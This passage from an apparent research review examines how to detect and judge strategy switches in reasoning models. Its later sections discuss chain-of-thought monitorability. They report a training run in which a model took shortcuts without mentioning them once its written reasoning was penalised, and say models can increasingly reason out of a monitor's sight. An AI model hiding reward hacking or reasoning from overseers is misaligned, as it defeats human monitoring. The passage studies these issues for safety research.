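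A model can make a bad switch and still reach the right answer, so the tokens it uses to recover need to be measured separately. In the *ARBOR* puzzles, after Qwen left a viable branch, it typically used 21% of the trace's tokens elsewhere before returning, or 38% when it had wrongly rejected the branch. Neither mistake made a wrong answer clearly more likely than in other traces of the same length on the same task. Some of those tokens may have gone into useful work on another branch, so the figures are probably upper estimates of the waste.

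*Beyond Final Scores* measures recovery in long engineering tasks. When a change makes the solution worse, the agent gets credit for how much of the lost score it regains and how quickly. GPT-5.5 earned 61% of the possible credit and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 32%. But GPT-5.5 went through about ten scored versions per run and Gemini fewer than three, so Gemini had far fewer setbacks to recover from. A test should report the number of setbacks along with the recovery rate. Such a test will also be expensive, since this evaluation cost about $100,000 in model use.

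Measures of behaviour can't replace the final score. Xiao and Yu also gave agents a wrong initial answer and told them to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. MiniMax M2.5 opened such evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, although it opened such evidence hardly more often than before. A test that rewarded only the search for contrary evidence would have scored MiniMax as the more improved of the two.

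### Is accuracy at a fixed cost enough?

One could argue that developers don't need to score the timing of a switch. If users care about right answers at a given price, developers can set a fixed token budget and measure accuracy. A badly timed switch matters only if it causes wrong answers or wastes tokens, and both affect the result. With this approach, nobody has to define a strategy, guess what a model would have done otherwise, or trust a judge's reading of the trace.

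*Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) describes a system that solves spatial problems in words and switches to a grid when it detects signs of trouble. On one benchmark, this raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 1.6 points and used 10.6% more tokens than always using the grid. Someone who knows the price of tokens can decide whether the added accuracy is worth the extra tokens without evaluating each switch.

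Accuracy at a fixed cost is probably the best measure for choosing between finished systems to do a known job. It also works well for comparing two switching rules in the same model, because most other things are equal. It works less well for comparing different models or finding out what to improve.

Suppose two models each start with a sound strategy on 60 of 100 problems. Model C completes 90% of its sound strategies but never switches, so it solves 54 problems. Model D completes only 75%, so it solves 45 of the 60. It also switches to a sound strategy on 12 of the other 40 problems and solves nine of those, for a total of 54. The equal scores don't show that C needs to learn to switch, while D needs to carry out its strategies more reliably.

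*Beyond Final Scores* reports a similar result. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal final scores (0.663 and 0.652), but GPT-5.5 was better at producing working changes (0.958 against 0.889), while Gemini scored higher for keeping good results and recovering from setbacks (0.920 against 0.858). Gemini had few setbacks, so its advantage came mainly from preserving its best result.

A fixed budget can also hide what a model is responding to. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that sometimes stopped returning useful results. The agents had eight actions to answer a question and could stop searching and answer from memory at any time. They recognised 97% to 100% of the failing tool's results as useless but usually kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer on one of 284 questions. When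 the software made it answer at that point, it was right on 114 of the 284.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues then compared two remedies. In the first, they told the agent its budget and that an unanswered question counted as wrong. In the second, they forced it to answer after it judged five results in a row useless. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six patterns of tool failure.

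| Model | Budget stated | Answer forced after five useless results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.8 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.1 | 57.2 |

For three of the four models, the scores were almost the same. But when the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, the smaller models that knew their budget mostly moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. When the tool was failing, they made about twice as many searches but got no more answers right. With the forced rule, the stopping point didn't change. Accuracy under the original budget therefore didn't show whether an agent had waited for the deadline or stopped because of the evidence.

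The researchers also measured this directly, by comparing decisions at the same step:

Δ = P(answer, if every result so far seemed useless) − P(answer, if the latest seemed useless but an earlier one seemed useful)

An agent that stops only because time is running out has a Δ of zero, and one that responds to a run of useless results has a positive Δ. When the budget was stated, the four models' values ranged from −0.20 to 0.00. Under the forced rule, which depends on such runs, they were between 0.33 and 0.37, as expected.

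Zhang, Wan and colleagues concede that waiting until the deadline doesn't reduce accuracy if the deadline is known and searches carry no penalty. Bad timing can also lower accuracy noticeably. In another test, the agents could switch to a working backup tool instead of giving up on searching. When the main tool failed throughout, Llama 3.1 8B had switched to the backup on only 17% of questions by its fourth action. Its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

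A positive Δ doesn't prove that the timing is good, either. The forced rule makes an agent give up on a tool after five useless results, even if the tool would have recovered on the sixth. To judge the timing, Zhang, Wan and colleagues compared the agents with the best simple stopping rule they could find in hindsight. Without the forced rule, the agents scored 6 to 13 points below that benchmark.

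## What the written reasoning reveals about the strategy in use

Researchers have to find a change of strategy before they can judge its timing, and most studies look for it in the text of the reasoning trace. They search for marker words, use a model as a judge, measure entropy, or combine these methods. Each method is prone to different errors, and even a perfect reading of the trace would miss a change that the model never wrote down.

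### Three detectors and their errors

The table shows how each detector could go wrong on the earlier algebra problem about the sum of two cubes.

| In the trace | Does the strategy change? | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes "Wait, the last term should be +20" | No | A word list counts "wait" as a switch |
| After several lines about the roots, it writes x³ + y³ = 1000 − 600 = 400 | Yes | A word list finds no marker |
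| It gives up factoring and uses the quadratic formula | No, since the plan is still to find the numbers | A model judge with a narrower idea of a strategy counts a switch |
| It gives "so" and "therefore" equal probability as the next word | No | High entropy looks like a change of course |

Word lists take little compute and are easy to reproduce, but many of the words also appear in reasoning that doesn't change strategy. The list that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used to preselect traces for GPT-4o to label includes "in fact", "contradiction" and "cannot be", all common in ordinary mathematics. In one trace they reproduce, a model looks for pairs of whole numbers by comparing prime factors. It finds that the two numbers would have to be equal, which the question rules out, and then continues comparing prime factors. The phrase "cannot be greater than 1" is enough for the trace to pass the word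 list, and GPT-4o labelled it as a shift even though the model's method stayed the same.

Word lists also miss shifts that the model makes without using a marker word. To estimate how many, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro had people read 100 mathematics answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B that contained no marker words. The readers found no shifts, but the sample was too small to rule them out. If 3% of such answers contained a shift, a sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The full detector found shifts in 2.6% of this model's mathematics traces, so unmarked shifts could be about as common as marked ones.

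A model judge can take the meaning of a passage into account, but its labels depend on its instructions. GPT-4o was told to count a new method, a new candidate answer, a corrected hypothesis or a resolved contradiction. The people whose labels were used to check GPT-4o's were told to answer yes only if the model changed its method, and to ignore small fixes. GPT-4o agreed well with the human majority, but the people were answering a slightly narrower question.

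d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also gave GPT-4o five differently worded versions of its instructions and compared the labels on 500 traces. For traces from before training, two versions agreed 98.3% of the time on average. Most of that agreement concerns traces in which neither version found a shift. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

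Here κ was 0.655. The two figures imply that each version flagged about 13 of the 500 traces and that any two versions had about eight of these in common. Such a pair agreed on only about half of the roughly 17 traces that at least one of them flagged. For traces from later in training, the same calculation gives about 60% agreement. All five versions required a marker word, so comparing them can't show how many shifts they missed because no marker word was present.

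Entropy doesn't depend on any particular phrase, but it measures uncertainty about the next token, which may have nothing to do with the plan. It can be much higher for a trivial choice of wording than for a real change of strategy. If a model gives "so" and "therefore" a 50% chance each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If it has learned to write "alternatively" after a failed attempt and does so with 95% probability, with one other token making up the rest, the entropy is only 0.20 nats.

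Peng and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring entropy only at paragraph breaks. Up to a fifth of the switches they detect could still be false, and their threshold doesn't limit how many real switches the method misses.

Average entropy over a whole answer is an even less reliable sign that the model changed strategy. In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's crossword traces, an increase of one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of a shift, but in mathematics it cut them by about 40%. An average can hide a brief rise at the moment of a switch, so these results don't count against measuring entropy at paragraph breaks.

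### Twenty-five thoughts or five percent

Wang and colleagues, who were studying underthinking, divided a single solution into 25 thoughts, while d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found a shift in only about one in twenty of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces. The choice of detector helps explain the difference.

| | Wang and colleagues | d'Aliberti and Ribeiro |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | Every change of direction within a trace | Traces with at least one shift |
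| What the judge looks for | A real change of direction, not just a habit of style | A marker word and a material revision of an earlier idea |
| If the judge is unsure | No stated rule | No shift |
| Length | 7,681 tokens in the trace with 25 thoughts | Prompt sets a limit of 750 tokens in mathematics |
| Text that the judge reads | The whole trace | At most the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning |

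The two figures would differ even if both judges agreed about every passage. A trace with 25 thoughts contains 24 changes of direction, but it would add only one to d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's count of traces with a shift. Length also matters, because the 25 thoughts averaged about 307 tokens each, and a 750-token answer would have room for only two or three thoughts of that length. The long trace also came from a different model, QwQ-32B-Preview.

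The 5% figure needs checking as well, because d'Aliberti and Ribeiro give several figures for R1.

| Where the figure appears | Task | R1 traces with a shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | Mathematics | 0.00–0.25 |
| Summary table | Mathematics | 4.96 |
| Detailed table | Mathematics | 4.70–5.17 |
| Detailed table | Crosswords | 0.96–1.83 |
| Detailed table | Sliding-block puzzle | 10.5–11.5 |

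The ranges cover different levels of randomness. The two tables agree, since the detailed one lists 793 shifts in 16,000 mathematics traces, or 4.96%, at the four levels the summary covers. The main text cites the detailed table for its much lower range, so that range is probably a mistake or left over from an earlier draft. The appendix also describes R1's sliding-block results as not yet available, although the detailed table includes them. The best figure for mathematics is therefore about 5%, but R1's rate on the sliding-block puzzle was twice as high.

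The figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B don't match either. At the highest randomness setting used for this model, one table reports shifts in 2.2% of mathematics traces, while a table comparing detectors reports 0.30% for the same method. On the sliding-block puzzle, the figures are 11.4% and 0.26%. The method starts from the word list and then applies a stricter test, so it shouldn't mark more traces than the word list alone, which marks 1.2% of mathematics traces in the comparison. The two tables therefore can't both describe the same traces correctly.

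The comparison is still useful for seeing how much the choice of detector affects the apparent harm. These are its results for mathematics.

| Detector | Traces marked (%) | Right if marked (%) | Right if not marked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker words alone | 1.20 | 26.1 | 30.1 |
| Marker words and GPT-4o's judgment | 0.30 | 16.2 | 30.1 |
| The strict definition of an "aha moment" | 0.08 | 2.2 | 30.1 |

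Shifts are associated with lower accuracy under all three detectors, but the difference is 4 points with the first, 14 with the second and 28 with the third. The results vary partly because each detector selects different problems. The strict definition, for instance, covers only problems that the model had usually failed before.

Readers therefore need to know how switches were detected to interpret a switch rate. To compare two rates, they need to know what counted as a switch, whether each rate counts traces that contain a switch or switches within a trace, how much of each trace the detector processed, and how long the traces were.

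### Paths through a model's hidden states

Better detectors would help only if the chain of thought reflects what the model is computing. It does contain useful information about behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading it as potentially far more effective for finding misbehaviour than looking at actions and outputs alone. But a chain of thought can show what a model is trying to do without recording each change of plan, and a model that reasons in its internal states can change its preferred answer without writing anything.

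A model's hidden states offer another way to look for changes. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo tried this in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, published in May 2026. They treated the hidden states at successive points in a trace as positions along a path, sampled every ten tokens, and measured how direct the path was:

directness = distance from first position to last / total length of the path

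Someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north covers 7 km and ends up 5 km from the start, so the directness is 5/7, or about 0.71. Directness ranges from 0 for a path that returns to its starting point to 1 for a straight path.

Longer paths tend to look less direct on this measure simply because they are longer. In a random walk with steps of equal length, the distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Directness is therefore roughly 1/√T after T steps, or 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000, even though the walker behaves the same way throughout. Since models write more on hard problems, their paths will seem to wander more on those problems even if their reasoning hasn't changed.

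Gjølbye and colleagues used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and logic. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models, then studied six reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the conventional models most similar to them. To remove the effect of length, they fitted

D = β₀ + β₁ log N + ε

for each model, where D is directness and N is the number of tokens. The remainder ε shows whether a path is more or less direct than expected for its length. They then calculated how strongly this remainder correlated with difficulty.

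For the reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it. Once corrected, paths tended to be more direct for their length on harder problems. The table gives the corrected medians for all three kinds of problem.

| Problems | Reasoning models | Conventional models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
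| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Training for reasoning seems to make a clear difference only in programming. On the logic problems, conventional models show the same pattern as models trained for reasoning. The size of the programming effect depends on the correction for length, and two of the alternative corrections gave less stable results for directness.

To test whether the paths were related to strategy, Gjølbye and colleagues used three model judges to label every sentence of the programming traces. In the four models distilled from R1, the corrected relation between difficulty and directness was most strongly associated with changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty. This association was weaker in QwQ-32B, and in Phi-4-reasoning the strongest association was with checking.

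This is only a correlation, as Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge. A model computes its hidden states from the text already written, so a sentence about a new approach may change the path simply because its words are different. Shared text could also explain much of the similarity between runs of the search agents that Mehta and Datta studied. Gjølbye and colleagues also altered the hidden states along a direction associated with difficulty, but stronger alterations didn't produce correspondingly larger changes in the paths. Because directness is a single number for the whole trace, it can't show where a switch occurred.

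### When training changes the words

The link between text and behaviour can also weaken if training acts on the text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which the company unintentionally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google reports that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the discussed shortcuts would have overstated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

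Rewarding or punishing the words that announce a switch could similarly change how often a model uses them without much changing how often it switches. Suppose a model changes strategy on 30 of 100 problems and uses a marker word in 27 of those cases. After training with a penalty on marker words, it changes strategy on 28 problems and uses a marker word in nine. Counting only the marked switches would show a fall of two-thirds, although switching fell by only 7%. A reward for reconsidering could lead to many more uses of "wait" and no more changes of strategy.

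The parallel is limited because a shortcut can earn a model undeserved reward, while a switch is often a legitimate way to reach the answer. The thought switching penalty also differs in that it doesn't train the model. Even without training, though, a model's words may not match its behaviour, as sometimes happened when Kim and colleagues blocked words of doubt.

SteadyThought's gains on Chinese problems are better evidence of a change in behaviour. Researchers could test such training more directly by removing the marker words from traces written before and after it, then having judges decide from the mathematics alone whether the solution method changed.

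Instructions about style could cause similar problems if models follow them to different degrees. OpenAI found that reasoning models are poor at controlling what they write in their chains of thought, and that this control declines with more post-training and longer reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase it, so the effect may depend on the kind of training. A request for brief reasoning might remove mentions of abandoned ideas from one model's traces and hardly affect another's, so a difference in their switch rates could come from the prompt.

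### Reasoning that is not written down

A model may also change strategy without writing anything, and this matters more as models get better at solving problems without visible steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), summarises one of the results that the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2026 from its tests of new models. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that models the institute had tested before could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes.

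OpenAI's November study links this ability to improvements in the base model, the model as it is before reinforcement learning. The study measures such improvements by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token in a text)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a written chain, and some architectural changes also helped. If the link holds, this ability should keep growing as base models improve, even if no developer is trying to increase it.

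When a model solves a problem without written steps, it may have compared several strategies internally or recognised the right method at once. This makes a low switch rate harder to interpret. Suppose an older model starts 40 of 100 geometry problems with coordinates and later switches to a shorter argument, while a newer model uses the shorter argument from the first line on those 40. The newer model may have learned to recognise these problems, or it may have considered coordinates and rejected them before writing anything. Its traces would contain no switches in either case, and its accuracy wouldn't show which explanation was right.

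Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's results, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This matters for overseeing agents because monitors often rely on the reasoning text as well as the actions (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Studies of switching rely on the same text, so they face the same problem. A detector that worked well on R1's long traces in 2025 may miss a larger share of changes in a newer model, which would look like a change in how often models switch.

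Outsiders can't read the full reasoning text of many proprietary models. In *Massive Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that summaries have replaced Gemini's raw reasoning, so users can no longer see and correct the model's wrong assumptions. One post is little evidence of how common this is, but OpenAI likewise withheld o1's raw chains and the unedited reasoning behind its unit distance proof.

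Summaries make all three detectors unreliable. A summary of the trace with 25 thoughts might include only three approaches. It might also add "alternatively" where the model wrote nothing similar, or present a long series of hesitations as one orderly change of plan. The entropy of the original tokens isn't available. Switch rates from summaries therefore can't be compared with rates from the full traces of open models.

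Agents leave a record of their actions as well as their written reasoning. Ye identified changes of strategy from the tools that agents called, and Lim and colleagues used the training runs that agents carried out. When Claude wrote a reinforcement learning program but never ran it, a reader of its output might have counted that as a change of strategy, but the record of training runs contained none. A model solving a mathematics problem without tools leaves no record of actions, so researchers still depend mainly on what it writes.
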